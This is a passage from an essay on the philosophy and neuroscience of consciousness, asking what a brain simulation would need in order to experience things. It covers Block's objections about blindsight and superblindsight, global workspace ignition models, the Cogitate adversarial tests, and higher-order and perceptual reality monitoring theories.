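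This is a serious practical problem for anyone building a partial simulation. A builder who included only what differed between seen and unseen trials might reproduce a brain rhythm that makes perception more likely and a memory process that follows perception, but simplify the activity in between. The result could accurately simulate what comes before and after an experience without producing the experience itself. A full functional copy avoids this problem as long as the substrate of the experience is part of the brain's functional organisation.

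But the substrate of experience might be a physical property of living tissue rather than a functional one, and the functional differences between seen and unseen trials might only cause this property or result from it. A silicon copy could then reproduce every functional prerequisite and consequence without having any experience. Comparing seen and unseen trials cannot rule this out, because the physical property and the functional change would always occur together in a human brain. Nor does the comparison support it, because we would expect the same results if the functional change were the substrate. The possibility therefore leaves step 4 open but gives no reason to accept it. Chalmers's thought experiments about replacing neurons one at a time address the issue more directly.

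### Block's objection to reasoning from blindsight

Other writers have argued from blindsight that the function of conscious experience must be to make information usable in reasoning and action. Their evidence is that patients with blindsight do not spontaneously reach for a glass of water in the blind region. If they are right, it may seem to follow that a simulation able to use visual information freely would have experience.

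Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, objects that this argument confuses two kinds of consciousness, experience and what he calls access consciousness. Access consciousness is close to awareness as defined here, but Block gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

If the patients' reports are correct, they lack both awareness and experience of the glass. The lack of awareness is enough to explain why they do not reach for it, because information about the glass has not got to the systems that control reasoning and deliberate action. (Block adds that the example is not fully realistic, because these patients probably could not make out the shape of a glass anyway.) The fallacy is to assign this obvious function of the awareness mechanism to experience without further argument. One could propose, without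 committing the fallacy, that the patients lack awareness because they lack experience, but this is a bold hypothesis, and blindsight is also consistent with several others. The awareness mechanism might produce experience, the two might be the same thing, or both might result from something else.

Block does not conclude that experience does nothing. *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, an earlier commentary by Block, argued that data Velmans had presented in support of that view counted against it. Block's 1995 article suggests that experience might be like the water in a hydraulic computer. The machine needs its water to work, but an electrical computer with the same organisation could do the same calculations without any. If experience is like this, a functional copy of the brain might use something else in its place. Block thinks too little is known about experience to judge whether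 such a substitute is possible.

Block makes a similar objection to Searle, who discussed epileptic patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano mechanically during a seizure. Searle took them to be totally unconscious and inferred that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative. Block replies that a patient who walks through a crowd presumably sees the people he avoids. The patients clearly had trouble with planning and decisions, but nobody had shown that they lacked experience. They remembered nothing afterwards, but this may just mean that their experiences left no memory.

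Bringsjord (1997), in *Consciousness by the lights of logic and commonsense*, defended Searle by adding the premise that if people lose an ability when they lose experience, and there is independent reason to think that experience is central to that ability, then one function of experience is to support it. As independent evidence, he cited the failure of artificial intelligence to produce creative computers. The added premise makes the argument valid, but the evidence is weaker now because computer programs have become far better at writing and mathematics since 1997. These programs support the claim that experience is central to creativity only if they are conscious or if what they do is not creative.

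### Superblindsight

Block also describes an imaginary patient, a superblindsighter, to show how someone might be aware of something without visually experiencing it. The patient has learned to prompt himself instead of waiting for an experimenter to ask for a guess. The thought that there is a horizontal line in his blind region suddenly comes to him, as the solution to a problem might, and he can use this information however he likes. But he says that he does not see the line, and that knowing about it is quite unlike seeing one in the healthy part of his visual field. If he is right, he has no visual experience of the line, though he may well experience the thought that it is there.

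A real superblindsighter would be a problem for structural coherence, but Block could not find one. Helen, a monkey, got around surprisingly well after losing almost all of her visual cortex, but some of it remained, and she may have been able to see. The patient G.Y. sometimes knew that a stimulus had appeared while claiming to see nothing, but he also seemed to have some kind of sensation. Block takes the lack of clear cases as a sign that awareness and experience are closely related in the human brain.

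Bogen (1997), in *An example of access-consciousness without phenomenal consciousness?*, suggested looking at patients whose cerebral hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. In most of these patients, only the left hemisphere produces speech. A patient may deny having any information about something shown only to the right hemisphere, yet act on it rationally. This is a real example of awareness without experience only if the right hemisphere has no experience of its own, so using it as one assumes what it is supposed to show. Bogen, who had long worked with such patients, believed that the right hemisphere does have experience, as did most others who knew them well.

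Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, denies that superblindsight shows that awareness can occur without experience. One reason to be cautious is that the superblindsighter's awareness is quite limited. He knows that there is a horizontal line, whereas a person who sees the line is also aware of such details as its length, colour and position. Structural coherence implies that such different kinds of awareness will go with different experiences, so it can partly accommodate the case. It would be harder to accommodate a superblindsighter who had all the information that sight provides and still saw nothing.

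Even then, he would not be a counterexample to organisational invariance. He says he does not see the line, while a sighted person says they do, so the two are not functional isomorphs. A faithful copy of a sighted person would also say that it saw the line. A challenge to invariance would need Block's more extreme example, a robot that is computationally identical to a person but has a silicon brain that does not support experience. Block considers such a robot conceptually possible. Chalmers can agree, since he claims only that the laws of the actual world rule it out.

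Superblindsight is more relevant to simplified simulations. Suppose a program analyses an image and passes the label "World Trade Center" to a system that controls reasoning, speech and action. The program would be aware that the picture showed the towers, because it could use this information for any purpose. But it might be more like the superblindsighter than like the patient who saw the towers.

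Subliminal processing shows that people do not experience everything intelligent that their brains do. Unconscious processing could still involve some experience if all information has an experiential side, perhaps even in a thermostat, which Chalmers considers as a speculative possibility. But any such experience would not be the patient's, so it would not amount to the patient seeing the picture.

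There is also good reason to look for an awareness mechanism. The picture was the same when the patient recognised the towers and when they missed them, so something in the patient's brain must have made the difference. If researchers could separate this mechanism from its prerequisites and consequences, they would know what makes a stimulus conscious in a working human brain. They would need a further argument to show that the same mechanism would make a simulation see the towers, and not merely know that they were there.

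## Would the simulation need the brain's system for sharing information widely?

One candidate for the awareness mechanism is a system that makes information from one part of the brain available to many others. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed such a system in 1988 and called it the global workspace. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache later suggested how neurons might implement it. According to their version, the global neuronal workspace theory, a simulation would need a workspace to be conscious of anything, and having the right kind of workspace would be enough to make it conscious, whatever it was made of.

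### From specialised processors to a broadcast

According to the theory, most of the brain consists of specialised processors that work quickly, in parallel and unconsciously. Some recognise faces, and others parse sentences. Each processor normally sends its results to only a few others. So a visual processor might identify the World Trade Center while the systems for speech and planning receive no information about it.

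The workspace is the network of long-range neurons that connects these processors. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on research into a language model, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say these neurons are spread throughout the brain, but more densely in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. The anatomy of the macaque brain fits this description reasonably well. In *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture from 2025–26, Dehaene cites a review by Markov and colleagues that found direct connections between 66% of pairs of cortical areas, and between 92% of pairs within a core of frontal, parietal and temporal areas.

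Suppose the patient in the earlier experiment recognises the towers after a 66-millisecond showing. A first wave of activity travels from the eyes through the visual processors, and a stronger picture produces a larger wave. The picture then has to compete with whatever else could enter the workspace, such as a voice in the corridor, because workspace neurons that code for one thing inhibit those that code for another. Attention favours some candidates over others. If the signal is strong enough, the workspace neurons and the visual processors begin to excite each other. At roughly 250 milliseconds, activity suddenly amplifies itself and settles into a sustained pattern across many areas, which is called ignition. The workspace can now broadcast the identity of the towers to the systems for speech, memory and planning. After a 33-millisecond showing, the first wave dies away without causing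 ignition.

*Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) describes ignition as the activation of a limited set of neurons rather than the whole network. These neurons are spread over many areas and all code for the same object. They suppress their competitors, so the workspace has a very limited capacity. That would explain why people absorbed in one task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit, and why they respond late to the second of two signals that arrive in quick succession.

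### What the theory requires of a simulation

*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of computation. C0 is unconscious processing. C1 is global availability, in which the system selects a piece of information and makes it flexibly available for computation and report. C2 is self-monitoring, in which the system keeps track of its own processing and so has some sense of being certain or mistaken.

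Dehaene illustrates the difference with a low-fuel light. A driver who notices it can mention it to a passenger, estimate whether there is enough petrol to get home, or look for another route. In the car itself, the reading may do little except switch on the light, which makes it an example of C0. A car that also used the reading to plan routes and answer questions would be closer to C1. For C2, it would have to represent facts about itself, such as how reliable its fuel gauge is. (Higher-order theories make a kind of self-representation the essential ingredient of consciousness.)

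A simulation of the visual areas alone would be at level C0, however accurate it was. It might distinguish the towers from thousands of other buildings, but every picture would in effect be subliminal for it, even one shown for a minute. Adding a workspace would provide C1, as long as there were processors to receive the broadcasts. Because a workspace on its own has nothing to broadcast and nowhere to send it, the theory supports only a modified version of the mechanism-alone claim, in which a simulation needs the workspace and some set of processors, though not necessarily the ones humans have.

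A simulation with C1 and C2 would need nothing further to be conscious. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is information entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", and that machines could reproduce this. They think the physical constraints on brains probably favoured large, specialised workspace neurons, but they call such details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can process information consciously. They expect a machine without a body or lasting memories to have a very different sense of self, but a detailed brain simulation could include both.

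This verdict depends on treating awareness and experience as the same thing. C1 is roughly awareness, and a simulation with C1 would experience the towers only if there is nothing more to experience than this kind of availability. Dehaene and Naccache expect the hard problem to disappear once scientists have explained in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information, but expecting this doesn't solve the problem. They also suspect that people who insist on something further are covert dualists or vitalists, who think that only biological brains have the missing ingredient. Chalmers doesn't fit that description, because he thinks that a silicon isomorph would have experience.

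### Ignition in one equation

Ignition itself is easy to simulate. Let *r* be the firing rate of a population of neurons, as a fraction of its maximum. Let *I* be the input from outside the population, and let *w* be the strength with which its neurons excite one another. A standard equation for the change in firing rate is

τ d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *F*(*wr* + *I*).

The term −*r* makes activity die away, τ sets how quickly, and *F* converts the total input into a firing rate. In this example, *F*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*x* − 0.5))), an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for small inputs, is 0.5 when *x* is 0.5, and approaches 1 for large inputs. The example also uses *w* = 1 and τ = 20 milliseconds.

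Without any input, this population has two stable firing rates, about 0.01 and 0.99. Between them, at 0.5, is an unstable balance point. Activity below it falls towards the low rate, and activity above it climbs towards the high one. If the population starts at the low rate and receives an input of 0.2 for 50 milliseconds, its activity rises to only about 0.08 and then fades. Doubling the input to 0.4 for the same time takes the activity past 0.5 after about 21 milliseconds and to nearly 0.9 by the end. When this input stops, the activity continues to rise to 0.99 and stays there.

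The input's duration matters as well as its strength. The weaker input would also trigger the jump if it lasted 200 milliseconds, because activity would then have time to pass the balance point.

The jump depends on feedback. If *w* is 0, the 0.4 input raises activity to about 0.25, and it falls back as soon as the input ends. A larger input produces a larger response, but no response sustains itself. Halving *w* to 0.5 also removes the high stable rate. A simulation could therefore contain all the right neurons and still fail to ignite because the connections between them were too weak.

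In this greatly simplified equation, nothing competes for access because there is only one possible content, and activity never ends once it has ignited. But larger models use the same principle. *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation*, which models the whole human brain, treats ignition as a region's switch from a low to a high firing rate when both rates are stable.

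### Ignition in models of the cortex

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux published a more realistic model in 2003. As Dehaene describes it, the model consists of spiking neurons arranged in a hierarchy of four areas. Signals travel up the hierarchy through fast AMPA receptors and back down through slower NMDA receptors. The first wave of activity increases steadily with the strength of the stimulus, but the later ignition is all-or-none.

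The model also reproduces the attentional blink, the effect that made people miss a word shown soon after an earlier target. While the first target occupies the higher areas, the second can activate the lower ones but cannot ignite the network. The model therefore predicted that people would either see the second target or miss it completely, and that the blink would last longer if the first target took more processing. In Dehaene and Changeux's 2005 model, stimuli of every duration briefly activated the two lowest areas, but only those above a certain duration ignited the two highest. The network could also ignite spontaneously, which could prevent an external stimulus from entering it.

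In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex. They represented each area by two populations of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, and based the connections between areas on anatomical measurements. To imitate a faint flash, they injected a small current into the primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds. Activity there rose roughly in proportion to the current and then returned to its baseline. On some trials, activity in the prefrontal and parietal areas reached a high, sustained level after about 200 milliseconds, and the researchers counted the flash as detected. On other trials, which differed only in random noise, prefrontal activity rose briefly or not at all.

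To see why this happened, the researchers reduced the model to one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Like the equation above, the smaller model had a low stable state, a high stable state and an unstable point between them. A stimulus temporarily removed the low state, so activity began rising towards the high one. If activity had passed the unstable point by the time the stimulus ended, it kept rising. Otherwise, it fell back.

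Klatzmann and colleagues chose the large model's settings to give one prefrontal area both a low and a high stable state, so the ignition of that area was built in. But they did not specify that about 17 areas would behave this way. The model also produced realistic ignition only if NMDA receptors made up a smaller share of the two receptor types in areas further from the senses. Measurements from the macaque cortex confirmed this prediction, with a correlation of −0.81 between the share of NMDA receptors and an area's place in the hierarchy.

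In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) also found an all-or-none change in people listening to faint sounds, even when they did not have to report what they heard. Klatzmann and colleagues note that without a report, activity in areas that prepare movements disappeared, but the frontal and parietal network still divided into high and low states.

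By contrast, *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* found that the late, persistent signals of conscious vision depended on participants reporting what they saw, and only the early, brief signals did not. Some of the sustained activity in these models may therefore be a consequence of conscious perception rather than part of its mechanism.

### The small-network argument

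These models reproduce ignition, but few people would say that a computer running one of them sees a flash. A workspace theorist can agree, because ignition is not the same as global availability. In the macaque model, the activity that spreads through the cortex indicates little more than that something happened, and the model has no systems for speech, reasoning or planning that could use this information. Klatzmann and colleagues claim only to model conscious access, and say they have not modelled self-monitoring or attention.

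However, adding what is missing might not take much. In 2007, Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner published the small-network argument. Many theories propose that some kind of processing, such as recurrent processing or the sharing of information, makes a system conscious. Networks of just a few neurons can do this processing, but hardly anyone believes that they are conscious. If these networks are not conscious, the theories have left something out.

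The equation suggests that a workspace could have only nine components and be simple enough for an electronics student to build in an afternoon. Three sensors, one each for light, heat and sound, would each connect to a separate self-exciting unit. The three units would inhibit one another strongly enough that only one could remain active, and each would connect to a buzzer, a motor and a memory. The device would select one signal, ignite, hold the signal and broadcast it to everything that can use it.

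One response is to accept that the device is very slightly conscious. Tononi and Koch accept a similar consequence of IIT, that some very simple systems have a minimal amount of experience. Dehaene and Naccache approvingly cite Douglas Hofstadter's complaint that people treat consciousness as an essence that a thing either has or lacks, so they might not object to intermediate cases. But workspace theory has no agreed way to measure how conscious the device is. It is also hard to see what a slight experience of heat would consist of in something that can only buzz, turn a motor and store a signal.

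A more attractive response is to require more of a workspace. The device's signals always have the same few effects, whereas a person who recognises the towers can use this information in a task they have never done before. The device also cannot combine one signal with another or notice that it has made an error. These differences probably mean that it lacks C1 as well as C2. But flexibility comes in degrees. A builder could add processors one at a time, each able to use what the others broadcast in new ways, and the theory does not specify how many would be enough. There may be no precise number, just as there is no precise number of grains that makes a heap, but the builder would still want to know roughly where the boundary was.

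Workspace theorists could instead limit the theory to brains. It would then explain why a person sees one picture and misses another, given everything else in a living human brain. A nine-component device would be irrelevant to it. That position is reasonable, but it gives up the claim, which Dehaene and Naccache clearly want to keep, that C1 and C2 are all that a machine needs.

The argument counts mainly against the claim that a minimal workspace would be enough for consciousness. It is no reason to think a simulation of an entire human brain would be unconscious, because such a simulation would contain far more than any small network.

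### Testing where the workspace is

The builder of a partial simulation also needs to know which brain areas to include. Workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex a central role, while integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested the two proposals against each other. The researchers, known as the Cogitate Consortium, included Dehaene, Koch, Tononi and other leading proponents of the two theories. Before seeing the results, the proponents and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and on what would count as a failure. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

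The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 participants. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) for 120 of them, magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, for 102, and electrodes in the brain for the other 34, who were epilepsy patients. All the participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few specified targets. Because no image was masked or faint, the researchers could examine how the brain represents a clear experience over time, but they could not compare it with an unconscious response to the same picture.

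The first test was whether the prefrontal cortex contains information about what people see. A computer could use recordings from electrodes there to tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, even when these categories were irrelevant to the task. With electrodes at the back of the cortex, its accuracy was above 95%. It could also tell which way a face was pointing, which participants could plainly see, from the electrodes at the back but not from the prefrontal ones. Prefrontal MEG recordings did allow 35% accuracy on the face's direction, slightly above the 33% expected by chance, but that signal may have leaked from areas further back. The prefrontal recordings also contained no detectable information about which particular face or object a person was seeing. These results fit IIT's prediction but only part of workspace theory's.

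The second test concerned how a picture stays in consciousness. Workspace theorists had predicted one brief ignition when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because the workspace would have to update to show a blank screen. The prefrontal cortex responded strongly when pictures appeared, but none of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pattern. A later, less restrictive search found one electrode that responded at both times, though earlier than predicted. IIT's proponents had predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture did. This happened at 25 of 657 electrodes, enough for the theory to pass. But information there about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while the face was still visible.

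In the third test, IIT required prolonged synchrony between early visual areas and areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces. Workspace theory required brief synchrony between these category areas and the prefrontal cortex. The measure the researchers chose in advance supported neither theory. Another measure showed brief links with the prefrontal cortex, which is closer to what workspace theorists expected, but this analysis was exploratory. IIT's failure is also somewhat uncertain, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas.

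IIT's proponents accepted that the prediction about synchrony had failed, but they concluded that areas at the back of the cortex are sufficient for consciousness and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary. This conclusion is stronger than the results justify, because all the participants had a working prefrontal cortex and the experiment did not test whether they would have seen anything without it.

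*Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have also published their own interpretation. They could explain the missing response when pictures disappeared by citing a prediction in Dehaene's lecture that conscious access need not last as long as the stimulus. A participant who had already checked that a picture was not a target might have been thinking about something else by the time it vanished, so its disappearance might never have entered the workspace. This is plausible, but the theorists had agreed beforehand that ignition should occur at that moment. A good test would be to repeat the experiment with participants who have to judge how long each picture lasts.

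The missing information about direction and identity is at least as serious. Dehaene still predicts that activity in the workspace, including the prefrontal cortex, contains a complete code for whatever a person is conscious of. The electrodes record many neurons at once, so they could miss a code that depends on fine differences between individual cells. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons more freely.

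Ferrante and colleagues point out that they tested the theories' proposals about the brain, not their mathematical or computational cores. If the prefrontal cortex is less important than workspace theorists think, they could place the workspace elsewhere and still say that any machine with C1 and C2 would be conscious. A simulation of the whole brain would include the workspace wherever it was, but a partial simulation might not. If its builders modelled the prefrontal cortex in detail and simplified the areas at the back of the brain, the simulation might be aware that it was looking at a face but lack information about which way the face was turned.

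## Would the simulation need to monitor its own perceptual states?

A workspace can broadcast the information that a picture shows a face without representing anything about the system that is looking at it. Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that this is not enough, because a perceptual state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. The perception of a face is a first-order representation because it is about something in the world, and a representation of that perception is a higher-order one. The basic reason for this view, given in Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, is that nobody consciously perceives an apple while being totally unaware of perceiving it. If higher-order theorists are right, some form of self-monitoring is the awareness mechanism itself.

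### Thoughts and monitors

The philosopher David Rosenthal thinks that the higher-order representation is a thought. A person who consciously sees red has both a perception of red and a thought that they are seeing red. The thought must not seem to the person to rest on inference. Someone who concludes from a therapist's remarks that they must be angry has a thought about their anger, but this does not make the anger conscious in the ordinary way. Similarly, a simulation that inferred from its log files that its colour area was active would have the wrong kind of thought. The higher-order thought is usually unconscious itself, which avoids an endless series of thoughts about thoughts.

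Requiring a system to monitor its own perceptual states may seem too demanding for infants and animals. Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université list the usual replies that the representation can be very simple and that the monitoring is automatic, unlike deliberate introspection.

In Hakwan Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, an automatic mechanism called the discriminator replaces the higher-order thought. It classifies sensory activity as reflecting the world at this moment or as coming from the brain itself, for example through imagination or noise. The brain would need such a mechanism because sensory activity doesn't always reflect what is present. Neurons that respond to faces also fire spontaneously, sometimes as fast as when a face is present. Visual areas carry information about objects that a person is holding in memory or merely expects to see. A brain that treated all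 this activity alike would constantly produce beliefs about things that weren't there.

Suppose activity in the visual areas represents a red dot. If the activity is strong enough and lasts long enough, the discriminator combines several cues to classify it. According to Michel, the most important cue is probably how far the activity exceeds the usual level of noise. Another is whether the signal changes with the person's intentions, which suggests that the brain is generating it. The discriminator then sends the belief-forming systems a pointer, which in computing is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. The discriminator's output amounts to "the signal at address 101 reflects the world right now". The belief-forming systems follow the pointer to retrieve the representation of the red dot, and the person becomes strongly disposed to believe that there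 is one in front of them. This disposition persists even if somebody tells them there is no dot.

Michel thinks the discriminator is probably in the prefrontal cortex. Because the discriminator sends pointers, the prefrontal cortex need not contain a full description of what a person sees. The Cogitate Consortium's failure to find information there about which way a face was turned is therefore much less of a problem for Lau's theory than for workspace theory. Fleming (2019), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, also proposes a simple higher-order state. It varies along a single dimension, from absent to present, whatever the stimulus is, and in his account reports of awareness depend on it.

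### A simulation without a monitor

Suppose a builder copies all of the patient's sensory processing but leaves out the discriminator. When the 66-millisecond picture appears, the simulated visual areas go through the same states as the patient's did on a successful trial. Another program could read these states and tell the towers from other buildings. According to Lau's theory, the simulation would still see nothing. Michel similarly concludes that a person whose discriminator fails to respond to a red dot might perceive the dot unconsciously but would in no sense consciously see it. Rosenthal's theory also implies that the simulation would see nothing if it has no suitable thoughts about its perceptions. Both theories therefore support the necessity claim.

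The simulation's behaviour would depend on what the builder put in the discriminator's place. If the builder put nothing there, sensory signals would not lead to beliefs. The simulation might press the right key when forced to choose, as patients with blindsight do, but it would not be inclined to believe that the towers were there.

Alternatively, the builder could connect the visual areas directly to the belief systems. The simulation could then talk about the towers, remember them and plan a route to them. But it would also tend to believe that things it was only remembering or expecting were actually there, even if the builder removed all random noise.

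Workspace and higher-order theorists disagree about this second simulation. Information about the towers is globally available in it, so Dehaene and Naccache's account implies that it is conscious of them. Lau's theory implies that it is aware of the towers without experiencing them. In *Computational correlates of consciousness*, Cleeremans (2005) proposes that a representation is conscious only if it is of good quality (for example, strong, stable and distinctive) and the system also represents that representation. This simulation could meet the first requirement but not the second.

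### Equal accuracy, different reports

Researchers can look for a monitor by changing how often people report seeing a stimulus while keeping their ability to identify it the same. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) briefly showed participants a square or diamond, followed by a mask that closely bordered it. Participants first chose between the two shapes and then said whether they had seen the target or guessed. With such a mask, accuracy falls and then rises again as the interval between the onsets of target and mask increases, so two different intervals can produce the same accuracy. Participants were about equally accurate at 33 and 100 milliseconds but said they had guessed more often at 33, a difference Lau and Passingham called relative blindsight.

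Brain activity differed only in the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which was more active at the longer interval. *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), a blog post that reproduces parts of the paper, notes that activity in the parietal cortex did not differ significantly even at lenient statistical thresholds. When Lau and Passingham compared correct with incorrect answers instead, they found differences across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. The mid-dorsolateral area could be part of a monitor, but it could also be involved in deciding whether to answer "seen" or "guessed".

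Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, obtained the same difference in reports from 30 students but explained it differently. At the short interval, the visual system merges target and mask into a single image with four small black triangles, from which a person can infer the target's shape. At the long interval, the person can see the shape directly. Participants could have been equally accurate at both intervals by using different cues, but less confident of having seen the target when they had to infer its shape.

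To test this, Jannati and Di Lollo used a task with only one cue. The target was two columns of three dots with one dot missing, and 22 new participants said which column was incomplete. Accuracy was about equal at intervals of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and also at 56 and 112. Within each pair, participants reported seeing the target about equally often, so relative blindsight had disappeared.

Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, reply that Lau's laboratory had since found the effect with stimuli for which the cues were better matched. They accept that the original experiment did not monitor stimulus timing carefully, describe the effect as small but replicable, and say that the laboratory has moved on to other methods. In *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, Maniscalco and Lau (2016) compared several computational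 models of the gap between accuracy and reported visibility. The best were hierarchical models, in which a later stage evaluates earlier perceptual processing. This supports the idea of a monitor, but the later stage might determine only what people report, not what they experience.

### Seeing less or saying less

Signal detection theory shows how two conditions can produce the same accuracy but different reports. Suppose each trial produces internal evidence *x*, with positive values favouring "square" and negative values favouring "diamond". The average value is 0.5 for squares and −0.5 for diamonds, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The averages are one standard deviation apart, so *d′* is 1. A person who answers "square" whenever *x* is positive, and "diamond" otherwise, will be right on Φ(0.5), or 69%, of trials.

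Now suppose the person says "seen" only when *x* is at least *c* away from zero in either direction. The proportion of trials on which they say this is

*P*(seen) = Φ(0.5 − *c*) + Φ(−0.5 − *c*).

They report seeing the target on 38% of trials if *c* is 1 and on 66% if *c* is 0.5. Their accuracy is 69% in both cases because *c* does not affect which shape they choose.

Lau's theory suggests why the effective criterion might differ. Suppose a second condition doubles both the signal and the noise, so the averages are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 2. Sensitivity and accuracy are unchanged. A discriminator that failed to adjust for the extra noise would keep its criterion at 1, which is now only half a standard deviation from zero. The person would therefore report seeing 66% of the targets, up from 38%.

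Michel uses this idea to explain several findings. In an experiment by Rahnev and colleagues (2012), adding noise to the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. People are also overconfident about what appears at the edge of their visual field, perhaps because the discriminator underestimates the noise there. Blindsight may result from the opposite error, if the discriminator is still calibrated to the higher level of noise that was normal before the injury and so classifies real signals as noise.

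But someone who had the same experience in both conditions could also produce the 38% and 66% by being more willing to say "seen" in one of them. Balsdon and Azzopardi (2015), in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, concluded that relative blindsight is a response bias of this kind. They replicated Lau and Passingham's effect, but it disappeared when they changed the criterion for counting a target as seen or used bias-free measures. Wording can affect the criterion. When Jannati and Di Lollo asked another group whether they "think that" they saw the target, instead of whether they "actually" saw it, reports of seeing became much more common but accuracy did not change.

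Peters and colleagues compare choosing a criterion for "seen" to choosing a cut-off for "overweight". If people in the United States are heavier on average than people in Hong Kong, more of them will weigh over 200 pounds. With a cut-off of 50 pounds, nearly everybody in both places would count as overweight, but the two groups would still differ in average weight. Similarly, a very lenient criterion for "seen" could hide a real difference in experience. They add that the two intervals alternated at random within each session, so a participant's general reluctance to say "seen" cannot explain the difference between the intervals. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, can also appear in the analysis as a change of criterion, even though the lines do look unequal.

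This reply shows only that Lau and Passingham's participants may have experienced the two conditions differently. If target and mask merged at one interval and looked separate at the other, participants could tell the conditions apart and might have used a different standard in each for reporting that they saw the target. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reports of seeing depend on more than accuracy better than it supports the claim that experience depends on a monitor. A simulation that copied the mechanism would say "seen" and "guessed" at the right rates whether the participants' experiences differed or only their standards did.

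### Unconscious sensory qualities

If a monitor makes a perception of red conscious, the perception may already have been red in some sense beforehand. Philosophers call the redness of a red experience, or the smell of coffee, a sensory quality. In *The Brain-Based Argument for Unconscious Sensory Qualities*, Marvan (2024) argues that exactly the same quality can occur unconsciously, although many philosophers think such qualities exist only in experience. On this two-factor view, the sensory areas first form the quality, and a separate process then makes it available to the person. The person feels the quality only when both factors are present.

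Rosenthal also accepts unconscious qualities, but he defines them by the role they play in telling stimuli apart. He holds that the way red appears to a person comes from the higher-order thought. Marvan objects that qualities so defined have little in common with what people normally mean by the word.

Marvan first argues from behaviour. People sniff less within about 150 milliseconds of an unpleasant smell, whether or not they are conscious of it, and he infers that the same quality causes the reaction in both cases. But he considers this argument limited, because unconscious states often influence behaviour less than conscious ones.

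Marvan relies more on evidence from the brain. The fusiform face area specialises in faces and, he argues, contributes directly to the conscious experience of them. It also responds strongly to unseen faces in some patients with parietal lobe damage, who fail to see a face on their left when another appears on their right. Since the area processes seen and unseen faces in much the same way, he concludes that the resulting qualities are the same.

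The similarity is not perfect. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* found that areas selective for faces and places represented these categories more strongly when participants reported seeing the stimulus, even after the researchers adjusted for mask strength. Marvan suggests that activity may be weaker on unseen trials only because the awareness mechanism is not acting on it, not because the quality is fainter.

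If red and green circles alternate more than about ten times a second, people see a steady yellow circle, but cells in early visual areas can follow up to about 30 alternations a second. Marvan says the brain may form both the yellow and the flickering red and green unconsciously, but only the yellow reaches consciousness.

A more basic problem is that activity in the face area might be necessary but not sufficient for the quality. The quality might appear only when this activity combines with the awareness mechanism, and the evidence about unseen faces would be the same. Marvan considers a similar possibility, that later brain areas add the quality. He thinks this is improbable but admits that his argument cannot conclusively rule it out.

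If Marvan is right, the simulation's sensory processing would supply the quality of red, and its awareness mechanism would make that quality felt. The mechanism need not be a monitor, since he thinks feedback between brain areas or global broadcasting could also make the quality felt. But it would have nothing to make conscious unless the simulated sensory areas produced qualities. His argument compares activity within human brains, so it does not show that a silicon counterpart of the face area would produce the same quality.

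Michel avoids this problem by combining Lau's theory with quality space theory, which holds that a colour's quality consists in how easily a person can tell it from other colours. Red, for example, is easier to tell from green than from orange. A simulation that reproduced all these relations would therefore have the qualities too. Lau, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, similarly describes what an experience is like in terms of its similarity to all other possible experiences. Anyone who thinks two people could share this whole structure with red and green exchanged will object that Lau and Michel have left something out.

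### Empty thoughts and simple monitors

A system can also be wrong about its own states. Suppose a person has a suitable thought that they are seeing red but has no perception of red at all, even an unconscious one. Higher-order theory is meant to explain what makes a perception conscious, but this person has no perception for the thought to make conscious. Rosenthal holds that the thought generates the appearance of red, so he can reply that things will seem to this person exactly as if they were perceiving red.

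The reply is consistent, but it makes the perception unnecessary for the experience. It implies that a program with no visual system could experience the World Trade Center if it had the right thoughts about seeing it. Anyone who accepts this is close to accepting the mechanism-alone claim. Others will see it as a good reason to reject Rosenthal's version of the theory.

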